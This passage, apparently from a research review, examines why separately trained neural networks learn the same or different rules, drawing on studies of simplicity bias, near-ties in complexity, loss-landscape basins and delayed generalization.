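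In one variant, the preference went further than a simplicity prior would justify. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature predict only 95 percent of the labels, while the complex features still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95 percent. Under a description-length score, encoding the exceptions in a large training set should take far more bits than encoding a boundary with a few extra pieces, so a sampler that weighed simplicity against fit would have switched to a complex feature. The networks did not switch, which suggests another cause. Perhaps they learned the simple feature first and then had little to gain from the others. Agreement between runs can therefore have causes other than a prior.

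Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, extended the collages to four images, any one of which was enough to predict the label: a handwritten digit, an item of clothing, a house number and a photograph of an object. In each experiment they trained 32 networks and repeated the procedure five times. All the networks used only the handwritten digit and scored no better than chance when it was uninformative. To get networks that used the other images, Teney and colleagues had to add a penalty that pushed networks trained together to differ. If we treat the 160 networks trained without the penalty in an experiment as independent, the share of runs that would follow another cue is probably below 2 percent. By the formula in the previous section, the prior's preference for the digit, βΔ, is then at least 5.7 bits.

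The agreement that Scimeca and colleagues found for colour is a similar case, but some of their other results were less extreme. When they left colour out of the competing cues, the networks relied on size. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, no cue dominated as colour had. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This order held across architectures and initializations, though the strength of the preference varied a little for one architecture.

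In most of these experiments the complexity gap is large by design. A digit is a much easier cue than the difference between a car and a truck, and one cut is simpler than four. Even a moderately sharp simplicity prior implies that runs will agree in such cases, so the experiments are compatible with the BERT results if the options available to BERT were closer in complexity. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has measured the complexity of the HANS rules and of the features used by Shah and colleagues on a common scale.

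Networks can diverge between training runs on images as well as on language. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks that were trained on photographs and could learn a new category from a single example. These networks tended to group objects by shape rather than colour, as people do. The strength of this tendency varied greatly between seeds of the same architecture and fluctuated during training, while classification performance stayed nearly the same.

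### Consistent learning in language models

More recent work on language models has found a good deal of agreement between runs, at least in how training proceeds. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models during pretraining. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and included transformers and two other architectures. In all of them, predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. Part of the study compared three architectures trained on identical text, with six seeds each. From the 80th training step onwards, the probabilities that any two of these models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

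A correlation of this kind is an average over ordinary text, where rival rules mostly make the same predictions. Two models could therefore agree closely on tens of thousands of everyday words and still disagree on the rare sentences where the rules make different predictions. The phases are good evidence that models learn simple statistics before complicated ones, whatever the seed, but weaker evidence about which rule a model ends up with.

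van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide a closer look at individual answers. They trained a family of language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, with the exception of two of the largest models, whose training had become unstable. Agreement on individual questions was only moderate. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it settled at about 0.5 early in training and stayed there. Agreement had briefly been higher, at about 0.7, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to the models all starting with the same wrong answers.

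Two models with the same score can give different answers to many of the questions. They may still follow the same rules. Small models give similar probabilities to different options on many multiple-choice questions, so slight differences in weights may be enough to change which option a model picks.

Tests of more specific behaviour have found agreement too. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine of the 160-million-parameter models from this family on a task involving a repeated name. All nine did worse than chance for a period partway through training, with an average accuracy of 27.7 percent at the lowest point. Replacing the repeated name with a different one weakened the preference for the wrong answer in every run, so the models shared a particular mistake as well as a low score. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across 3,264 combinations of a grammatical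 phenomenon and a training setup, and found that the seed usually made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was at least 0.16.

### Whether divergence shrinks with scale

If larger networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity, as Huh and colleagues proposed, the random seed should affect the outcome less as networks grow. The most detailed evidence comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, for which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained up to 250 networks at each size and looked at the whole distribution of outcomes. They found that increasing network size can make runs agree more or less, depending on the task and the starting size.

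In one task, networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. Single-layer networks added numbers of the familiar length perfectly but always failed on the longer ones. Their runs agreed because none could learn a method that worked at any length. With three layers, some runs succeeded and formed a separate group, while others with the same settings still failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew further. Runs therefore disagreed at intermediate sizes, between networks too small to learn the general method and networks large enough to learn it nearly every time.

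Zhao and colleagues obtained a similar result with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models from Alibaba. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with 80 different sets of random weights, and continued training from each on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format.

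This result may not show that divergence disappears with scale. The larger model was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size was not the only difference. Runs of the larger model also split into groups when the mixture contained fewer questions, which suggests that scale changed where the split occurs but did not remove it. The split is not seed-to-seed divergence in the sense used here, because a model that cannot produce an answer in the right format has failed to learn part of its training task.

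Question formation is a better test, because both rules fit all the training questions. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks of each size on a mixture in which 90 percent of the other sentences had a structure that favours the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues had earlier found that such mixtures affect which rule networks learn. The three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent on the test sentences, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100 percent, and some scored zero. The larger networks were thus more systematic individually, but differed more sharply from run to run in the rule they learned. A stronger simplicity bias might explain why they settled on clean rules, but it did not lead them all to the same one.

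There is little evidence from much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any tested change to the data or training recipe. The share of answers without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Yet all three runs reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, so, as with BERT, only some traits varied between runs. The comparison did not test rival rules, and the model's design, which sends each input through only some of its parts, may have increased the variation.

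The main obstacle to better evidence is the computing power that repeated training runs require. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for this reason, and they mention an earlier set of ten 7-billion-parameter models that its developers had not released. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning, and uses three itself. Three runs can reveal a large spread, but they are weak evidence that runs agree. If one run in five followed a different rule, a set of three would miss it about half the time.

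## Near-ties in simplicity between rival rules

When two rules are almost equally simple, βΔ is close to zero even under a sharp prior, so by the split formula the runs should divide almost evenly. A defender of the simplicity view can therefore accept that runs diverge without weakening the prior, provided the rules really are nearly tied. The hard part is finding independent evidence of the tie, since inferring it from the split it is meant to explain would be circular.

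### Exact ties from symmetry

For one much-studied task, simple arithmetic shows that the rival rules are equally simple. The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 30 percent of the possible pairs and worked out from the weights how the networks found the answer. The networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that each number has an angle. They add the angles of the two inputs and give the highest score to the number whose angle matches the total.

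The numbers can go around the circle in different orders, depending on the frequency. At frequency 1, each number sits 1/113 of a turn beyond the previous one, and at frequency 14 it sits 14/113 of a turn beyond. There are 56 distinct frequencies. A network combines several of them, because their scores add up at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. All five runs with the main setup used this method, but with different frequencies. One run relied on 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, another on 40, 44 and 53, and no two runs had more than one frequency in common.

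The frequencies tie because 113 is prime. Multiplying the numbers from 0 to 112 by 14 and taking remainders mod 113 only shuffles them, because no two give the same remainder. The shuffle also preserves addition, since 14a + 14b = 14(a + b). A network that uses frequency 1 on the shuffled numbers is therefore the same as one that uses frequency 14 on the original numbers. The distribution of random initial weights doesn't depend on how the numbers are labelled, so every frequency is equally probable before training. A sample of training pairs may favour some frequencies by chance, but training on all pairs removes that bias. Here Δ is zero in the network's own prior, and no value of β can make the runs agree.

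McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, checked this on a much larger scale. Across 100,000 seeds with the prime modulus 89, each frequency turned up about equally often. The same was true for 91 (7 times 13), where the symmetry is only partial because multiplying by 7 sends several numbers to the same place. Frequencies can therefore be nearly tied without an exact symmetry. With a modulus of 66, however, networks learned some of the frequencies that share a factor with the modulus more often than others.

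The initial weights appear to break the tie. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved for a simplified two-layer network that each hidden unit starts with a mixture of all the frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, with its input and output weights best aligned, then grows exponentially faster than the rest until it dominates the unit. In their experiments with a modulus of 23, the 512 units of a network together covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise reports an even spread of frequencies across units. In networks this wide, which frequency each unit learns depends on chance, but every run ends up with the full set, so ties between the parts of a network need not make whole networks differ.

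Even when whole networks differ in frequency, they do not show seed-to-seed divergence in the sense used here, because the runs of Nanda and colleagues all learned to give the right answers. The differences appear mainly in the scores for wrong answers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used a modulus of 31 and found a correlation of just 0.446 between the output scores of runs that differed only in their initial weights. Modular addition shows that exact ties exist and that the seed breaks them, but not that ties explain why runs treat unfamiliar inputs differently.

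Without a symmetry, options that look equally simple may not be tied, and networks may learn one much more often than another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, which a network can do with any of several sets of matrices of various sizes. Over 50 seeds, the networks most often learned the set of one-by-one matrices and one of the two sets of four-by-four matrices. They learned the other four-by-four set much less often, although it is the same size and performs better for a given total size of weights. They never learned the six-by-six set. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn the simpler sets, but found only a loose tendency to do so.

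### Training data that bring the rules closer together

No symmetry turns the linear rule for forming questions into the hierarchical one, so any tie in simplicity between them must have another cause. Qin and colleagues showed that the rest of the training data strongly affects which rule a model learns. They trained transformers from scratch on two tasks, question formation and tense inflection, with 50 seeds for each training set.

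In tense inflection, the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present tense, so "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" becomes "My zebra behind the peacock smiles". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, while the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject. Both rules give "smiles" here because both nouns are singular. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the linear rule wrongly gives "smile".

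The networks trained to form questions also had to copy some statements unchanged. These statements never showed how to form a question, so Qin and colleagues could vary them while leaving the questions ambiguous. Some were centre-embedded, meaning that a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end.

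All the networks formed familiar kinds of question perfectly. When the copied statements were all centre-embedded, most runs also followed the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar kinds of question. When 99 percent were right-branching, the runs consistently followed the linear rule. Lopsided data thus made the runs largely agree, and the main kind of statement determined which rule they followed. Without any centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned either rule, and their accuracy was about 25 percent, close to guessing.

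Mixed data produced a split. When a tenth of the copied statements were right-branching, some runs ended near 100 percent on the unfamiliar questions and others near zero. Still others never settled, and their accuracy swung up and down during training while their performance on familiar questions stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by total variation:

TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

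where Acc_t is the accuracy on unfamiliar questions at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. They recorded a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, which gives about 150 per run. A run that switches once from 0 to 100 percent has a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points, while one that swings by 20 points between successive checkpoints has a total variation of 20. Whatever the mixture, every run with low total variation ended at either 0 or 100 percent. The less stable a run was, the less consistently it applied either rule.

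The results for tense inflection were similar. With only 5 percent centre-embedded sentences, most runs scored below chance on unfamiliar right-branching sentences and near chance on centre-embedded ones. As that share rose to half, most runs came to follow the hierarchical rule on both kinds.

Near-ties are a natural explanation for the split among the stable runs. A network that must copy centre-embedded statements has to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun. Once it can do that, the hierarchical rule for questions may take only a few extra bits. If the statements are nearly all right-branching, word order is usually enough, and the linear rule may take fewer extra bits. At some mix of the two statement types, both rules should take the same number of extra bits. Qin and colleagues similarly argue that the data determine which rule a simplicity bias favours.

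The width of the mixed range is harder to explain this way. Mixing 1 percent right-branching statements into a centre-embedded set sharply reduced the chance of learning the hierarchical rule, and at 10 percent the stable runs still fell into two groups. If β is close to 1, the gap must have stayed within a few bits of zero while the number of right-branching statements rose from about 500 to 5,000. That is possible if the extra statements gave the network little new information, but nobody has measured the gap.

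### Three levels of diversity

Qin and colleagues also varied how many sentence structures the copied statements contained. They counted structures by their syntax trees, which show how words group into phrases, so "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one structure. For each level of diversity, they recorded total variation and the share of runs that had committed to a rule, defined as scoring above 95 or below 5 percent on unfamiliar questions.

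With centre-embedded statements, they found three regimes:

| Number of syntax trees | Behaviour of the runs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable, with inconsistent results |
| 50 or more | Stable, following the hierarchical rule |

Networks trained on the least diverse sets applied the hierarchical rule only to sentences whose structure resembled one they had seen, and did no better than guessing on very different structures. The same three regimes appeared when 99 percent of the statements were right-branching and only the structure of the remaining 1 percent varied, but the most diverse sets then led the runs to the linear rule.

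These results add a third competitor, memorizing how to treat each structure. Memorizing takes few bits when there are only a few structures, but every new one adds more, whereas a general rule takes roughly the same number of bits however many structures it covers. The two must be tied at some level of diversity. Whether that tie could explain the whole unstable range depends on how many bits each extra structure adds.

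### An independent estimate of the gap

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) provides a rough estimate for a related task, in which networks learn to make verbs agree with nouns. It compares four grammars, each of which is a set of rules for generating sentences. A grammar with fewer and simpler rules has a higher prior probability, and one that makes the training sentences more probable has a higher likelihood. Expressed as description lengths, the totals are as follows:

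| Grammar | Total for 120 kinds of sentence | Total for 12 kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1,451 bits | 293 bits |
| Linear | 1,782 bits | 317 bits |
| List of memorized sentence types | 7,417 bits | 449 bits |
| Any kind of word may follow any other | 3,398 bits | 248 bits |

With 120 kinds of sentence, the hierarchical grammar's total is about 330 bits shorter than the linear grammar's, and transformers trained on such sentences made the main verb agree with its subject nearly every time. With 12 kinds, the transformers scored about 50 percent and showed no preference for either rule. The gap was then only about 24 bits, but a prior with β equal to 1 would still make the hierarchical rule millions of times more probable. On this estimate, a near-tie does not explain the lack of preference. A likelier reason is that the loosest grammar has the shortest total, so a learner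 with a simplicity prior might adopt neither rule.

The estimate is sensitive to how one counts the data. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* counts each kind of sentence once, although the networks trained on 50,000 sentences. The linear grammar fits the 120 kinds slightly better, by about 0.28 bits each. If every training sentence counted, this advantage would grow to nearly 14,000 bits, far more than the 364 bits that the hierarchical grammar saves through its shorter description. The counting method can therefore reverse the order of the rules, so the figures are too uncertain to establish a near-tie of a few bits. Qin and colleagues also object that this Bayesian account does not explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule later than the linear one, or why they learn it in only some runs.

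The estimate is more useful for the question of memorization. Describing the list of memorized types takes about 405 bits for 12 types, or 34 bits each, and about 6,600 bits for 120, while the description of the hierarchical grammar grows only from 244 to 529 bits. Greater diversity therefore makes memorization relatively longer to describe, which agrees with what Qin and colleagues found. At 34 bits per structure, going from 5 to 20 syntax trees would shift the balance by about 500 bits. With β equal to 1, a near-tie could cover at most a single step in that range. Unless a network needs far fewer bits per structure, something else, possibly unfinished training, must keep the runs unstable across the rest of the range.

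A single network can also contain both rules. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* examined a question-formation network partway through training, when it answered 30 percent of the unfamiliar questions correctly. Switching off some of its attention heads left a smaller network that followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, and switching off a different selection left one that always followed the linear rule. Both smaller networks remained accurate on familiar questions, and the same procedure failed on networks with random weights. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a linear network inside. Two rules that fit the data equally well can therefore coexist in one run, whereas the split formula assigns each run a single rule.

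### How fast a tie passes as data accumulate

If one rule fits the data slightly better than the other, the amount of data can create a tie. In the score that Marty and colleagues use, known as a two-part code, the expected total for N examples is

total bits = L + N × c,

where L is the length of the rule's description and c is the average number of bits needed to record each label. The tie comes at the number of examples where the longer, more accurate rule overtakes the shorter one.

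To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one version, the digit's colour matched the label about three quarters of the time, and its shape always matched. In another, the shape matched 85 percent of the time, but a network could get the label right every time by memorizing small patterns at the edge of the image that showed how to read the colour. The theory predicts that as the training set grows, networks will switch from colour to shape in the first version and from shape to patterns in the second.

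The prediction requires an estimate of L for each feature. Marty and colleagues trained fresh networks on larger and larger sets in which only that feature was informative. After each stage, they measured how well the network predicted the labels of the next batch of examples. They then added up the loss, in bits, from the stages before performance levelled off, and used the total as their estimate of L. A rule is simple on this measure if a network can learn it from few examples.

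Across all the variants tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This is good evidence that a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy governs which feature a network uses. The simplicity measure depends on the same kind of network whose behaviour it predicts, so the result shows that features which are easy to learn alone also win when they compete. It is weaker evidence about simplicity in a neutral programming language. Predicted and observed switching points can also be highly correlated even if the theory cannot locate a tie to within a few bits.

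That degree of precision matters because near-ties pass quickly. Suppose one rule takes 200 bits to describe and another takes 260, and the cheaper rule loses 0.06 bits per example relative to the other. The difference between the totals is 60 − 0.06N bits:

| Training examples | Which rule is ahead | Share of runs following the other rule, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Cheaper rule, by 12 bits | 0.02% |
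| 950 | Cheaper rule, by 3 bits | 11% |
| 1,000 | Neither | 50% |
| 1,050 | More accurate rule, by 3 bits | 11% |
| 1,200 | More accurate rule, by 12 bits | 0.02% |

The rules are within 3 bits of each other only between 950 and 1,050 examples. The window should be even narrower in the first version of the digit task. A rule that is right three quarters of the time falls behind a perfect one by about 0.81 bits per example, so the difference would go from 3 bits in one rule's favor to 3 bits in the other's within about seven examples.

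A weaker simplicity prior would move the window without widening it. If β is 0.1, the 60-bit difference in description length counts for only 6 bits, and the rules tie at 100 examples. They are then within 3 bits of each other between 50 and 150 examples, again a span of 100. The window widens only if each example counts for less than the theory assumes.

In Marty and colleagues' experiments, the networks' average reliance on one feature fell gradually around the predicted point while their reliance on the other rose. Marty and colleagues suggest that networks in this range combine the two features. But their curves average over ten runs for training sets of up to 500 examples and three runs for larger ones, so the gradual change could also come from individual runs switching abruptly at different points. The runs used different random samples of the data as well as different seeds, which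 would spread out the switching points a little. Results for individual runs on identical data would show how much of the crossover comes from networks blending the features and how much from disagreement between runs.

None of this applies to a strictly ambiguous training set, where more examples of the same kind can't create or break a tie. In the BERT experiment of McCoy and colleagues, a near-tie could have arisen if the few training pairs that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut offset the extra complexity of the correct rule. But the worked example suggests that the training set would have had to be the right size by coincidence.

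### Choosing one rule or averaging both

Even a perfect tie makes runs disagree only if each run chooses one of the tied rules. A learner could instead average the rules' predictions, weighting each rule by its posterior probability. All runs would then make the same prediction.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found behaviour close to this kind of averaging in small transformers. In one task, the networks were given sequences of coloured balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next ball. A network could memorize the limited set of training urns and identify which one a sequence came from, or it could estimate the mix of colours from each sequence alone. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training urns, but that strategy takes longer to describe when there are many of them.

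The researchers estimated the complexity K of each strategy with ordinary file compressors and assumed a prior proportional to 2^(−K^b), where b is a number fitted to the networks' behaviour. The resulting formula has only two other fitted numbers, and it predicted the networks' outputs closely. In a linear regression version of the task, it accounted for 97 percent of the variation on average. Where the formula gives the two strategies about equal weight, the networks' predictions lay between those of the two strategies.

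Evidence also grew more slowly than the number of examples, which widens the range over which two strategies are nearly tied. If the evidence in the worked example grew with the square root of N and the tie stayed at 1,000 examples, the 3-bit window would double in width, from 950 to 1,050 examples to about 900 to 1,100, but would still be narrow.

The fitted penalty for complexity shrank as networks got wider. If this holds generally, rules of unequal complexity would come closer to a tie in larger networks, the opposite of what Huh and colleagues proposed. But the study covered only small networks and sequences from the training urns, so it does not show how larger networks choose between rules on unfamiliar inputs.

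These transformers blended two strategies, while the stable runs of Qin and colleagues each followed a single rule. Near-ties can explain why different runs settle on different rules. To predict when this will happen, the simplicity view must also explain when networks settle on one rule and when they blend rules, which a prior over rules does not do.

### Whether near-ties are too convenient

A critic can fairly ask why rival rules should so often be nearly tied. To calculate how often near-ties should occur, suppose that across many ambiguous tasks the complexity gap is equally likely to take any value from −50 to +50 bits, where the sign shows which rule is simpler. Call a task mixed if at least 5 percent of runs follow the less common rule. By the split formula, this requires a gap of less than log₂(19)/β bits, or about 4.25/β, in either direction.

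| Sharpness β | Largest gap that gives a mixed task | Share of tasks that are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 bits | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.5 bits | 17% |
| 0.1 | 42.5 bits | 85% |

Mixed tasks should therefore be unusual but not extraordinary under a sharp prior, and the norm under a gentle one. The range of 50 bits is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If gaps ran from −500 to +500 bits, a prior with β equal to 1 would give mixed outcomes in fewer than 1 percent of tasks. So under a sharp prior, near-ties can be a common explanation for divergence between runs only if the rules that compete in practice tend to be close in complexity.

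The best answer to the critic is that researchers look for tasks in which two rules both seem plausible, and such rules are likely to be closer in complexity than a random pair. Qin and colleagues also adjusted their training data until the rules competed. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a surprising split between runs than a result in which every run did the same thing. If 8.5 percent of tasks give mixed results and a mixed result is ten times as likely to be published, nearly half of published results will be mixed.

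Researchers can also select tasks on which networks are likely to agree. To demonstrate simplicity bias, Shah and colleagues built tasks with one very simple feature and many complex ones, and their networks agreed almost completely. The published experiments are therefore a poor guide to how common mixed outcomes are.

An unselected sample of tasks would be much more informative. Researchers could write down a large family of rules, draw pairs from it at random, and build a training set for each pair that both rules fit perfectly. They would estimate each pair's complexity gap before training, then train perhaps 50 networks on each training set. If a twentieth of runs follow the less common rule, 50 runs have a 92 percent chance of including at least one that does. With gaps spread evenly from −50 to 50 bits, 20 tasks should include about two mixed ones if β is 1 and about 17 if β is 0.1.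 This would take a thousand training runs, which is feasible for small networks.

Which tasks split the runs would be as informative as how many do. If near-ties under a sharp prior cause the splits, they should cluster where the measured gap in complexity between the rules is small, and lengthening one of two tied rules by 10 bits should make the runs almost unanimous. If splits were just as common at gaps of 40 bits as at gaps of 4, near-ties could not explain them. Either the prior is gentle, the measure of complexity is wrong for these networks, or training does not follow the prior.

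Near-ties cannot explain at least one existing result. In the lookup-table experiment of Liška and colleagues, nearly all the networks missed a rule that was simpler by roughly 500 bits. If that estimate is even approximately right for the networks, the rules were not close to tied in simplicity.

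## Optimizer noise, unfinished training and decision boundaries

When many runs fail to learn a rule that is clearly simpler than its rival, a defender of the simplicity view can reply that training is too noisy to follow the prior exactly. This could mean three things. Chance events early in training may lock runs into different basins, which would mean that chance can outweigh the prior. Training may have stopped before some runs reached the rule they were heading for, in which case the prior would only need more time to take effect. Or the runs may have learned almost the same function and hardly diverged, with a right-or-wrong test magnifying the small difference between them.

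### How to test whether two networks share a basin

A basin is a region of weight space where the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is low, with higher loss between it and other such regions. Weight space has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so researchers usually examine just the straight line between two trained networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this procedure on image classifiers:

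1. Train a network for k steps, then make two copies of it.
2. Finish training both copies, giving each its own random order of examples and its own random alterations of the images.
3. Mix the two sets of final weights in different proportions. An equal mix sets every weight halfway between its values in the two copies.
4. Measure the error of each mixed network.

If θ₁ and θ₂ are the final weights, L is the loss and α is the proportion of θ₁ in the mix, the height of the barrier between the two networks is

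barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1−α)L(θ₂)].

Two networks are linearly mode connected if this is close to zero, and researchers then usually treat them as sharing a basin.

When Frankle and colleagues copied networks before any training, only the copies of a very small digit classifier ended up connected. For the larger networks, the mixed networks did no better than random guessing. Copies made later stayed connected, starting at 3 percent of training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and at 20 percent for the larger ResNet-50. On two of the architectures, Frankle and colleagues also gave the late copies a full-length training run. These copies still ended up connected, so having less time to separate does not by itself explain why late copies stay connected.

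Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise. Their two copies saw the same examples in the same order and differed only by a small change to one copy's weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier between the copies. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5 percent of the way through training. Reordering the units of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the copies were probably not the same network with its parts rearranged. "Optimizer noise" is a slightly misleading name, because early training amplifies any small difference. Fixing the order of the examples would therefore not stop runs with different initial weights from diverging.

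Networks in separate basins can learn the same rule. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks from ten different sets of random weights, so the networks probably ended in separate basins, yet all of them relied on colour. Early lock-in to a basin can therefore explain divergence only if different basins correspond to different behaviour.

### Two basins among the BERT runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found such a correspondence among the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues. They measured the loss along the line between every pair of runs, using ordinary MNLI sentence pairs. Their distance between two runs was the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of that line. It picks up a local hump even where the line as a whole sags. Grouping the runs by this distance gave two clusters:

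| | Larger cluster (88 runs) | Smaller cluster (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on HANS pairs where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of that HANS accuracy between runs | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Juneja and colleagues call the runs that score well on these HANS pairs "generalizing" and those that score badly "heuristic", although even the better cluster averages well below chance. They think the clusters differ in whether a run uses grammar at all. Runs in the smaller cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger one are sensitive to grammatical units, which makes them more likely to use the constituent shortcut.

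Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found a similar division by another method. They took the ten best and ten worst runs on the overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Joining networks at early layers barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. In roughly the last quarter of the network, joining two runs from the same group still barely reduced accuracy, but joining a good run to a bad one reduced it a lot. The runs therefore seem to share their early processing but differ in how they use it.

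The evidence that runs cannot leave their basin is weaker. Juneja and colleagues looked for movement between clusters in a second set of 100 BERT runs, which they had trained to recognize duplicate questions. Within the heuristic cluster, runs near the edge drifted towards the larger cluster, while runs near the centre moved further in. But training lasted only three passes through the data, and the two clusters performed almost the same on unfamiliar sentences, averaging 0.424 and 0.436 on a scale from 0 to 1.

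Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the two MNLI clusters along which the loss stayed nearly constant, so the basins are connected. When they trained the new classifier layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole network, the clusters largely disappeared. They had expected this because training that layer alone is a problem with a single basin, so every run starts full fine-tuning from much the same place. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. More pretraining does not always bring runs together. In two of the language tasks that Kwok and colleagues tried, BERT models fine-tuned from the end of pretraining had higher barriers than those fine-tuned from earlier stages.

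The basins explain only part of the variation in accuracy on the overlap pairs. By the figures in the table, the difference between the two cluster averages accounts for about 29 percent of the variance. The other 71 percent lies within the clusters, almost all of it among the 88 runs that share the larger basin. A run's exact position relative to the two clusters predicted its accuracy better than cluster membership did, and Juneja and colleagues note that behaviour changed gradually near the boundary between the clusters.

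### Whether a prior that noise can override is strong

An 88–12 split corresponds to a preference of about 2.9 bits, or roughly 2 to 4 bits after allowing for sampling error. A Bayesian sampler would produce the same split if the posterior probability of the bag-of-words behaviour were 12 percent, so the split alone does not show that noise overrode this preference.

Noise overrides the prior only if the share of runs in each cluster differs from the posterior. Suppose β is 1 and the larger cluster's behaviour is 10 bits simpler. Only about one run in a thousand should then land in the smaller cluster. The actual share is much larger, so noise would have cancelled about 7 of the 10 bits. Whether such a prior is still strong depends on how noise affects larger gaps in simplicity. If it always cancels about 7 bits, a rule with a 20-bit advantage would still lose only about 0.01 percent of runs,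 and the prior would be strong except in close cases. If noise instead cancels 7 bits in every 10, the same rule would lose about 2 percent of runs. Training would then behave exactly like a Bayesian sampler with β equal to 0.29, so calling the prior sharp would not change any prediction about which rules the runs learn.

The image collages of Shah and colleagues and of Teney and colleagues favour the limited kind of noise, because all of those networks relied on the simplest cue even though they had the usual random weights. The lookup tables of Liška and colleagues fit neither kind. Only about 2 percent of those networks learned to chain the tables, which is the simpler rule. Noise that favours neither rule can push the split towards 50–50 but cannot make the simpler rule rare, so something must have pulled the runs systematically towards the longer rule.

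One possible explanation is that whichever rule a network learns first blocks the other. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) reports a case of this in BERT's pretraining. Some attention heads abruptly start to focus on grammatically related words between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the network gets better at grammar soon afterwards. Penalizing this pattern for the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps. But when the penalty lasted past roughly step 6,000, by which time the network had learned a competing strategy, the model did worse and the pattern stayed blocked for a long time. Without any penalty, all the seeds developed the pattern at about the same point. Early events can therefore have lasting effects even when every seed develops the same way, and this departure from the simplicity prior has little to do with noise.

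### Runs that stop too soon

Engineers often stop training when accuracy on familiar examples no longer improves. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that this can be far too early to judge which rule a network will follow. They trained transformers on question formation and tense inflection for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each of five depths. At the usual stopping point, networks of the best depth averaged below 40 percent accuracy on unfamiliar questions and below 50 percent on unfamiliar tense examples. By the end of training, these averages had risen to almost 90 percent and almost 80 percent. The researchers call this delayed improvement structural grokking.

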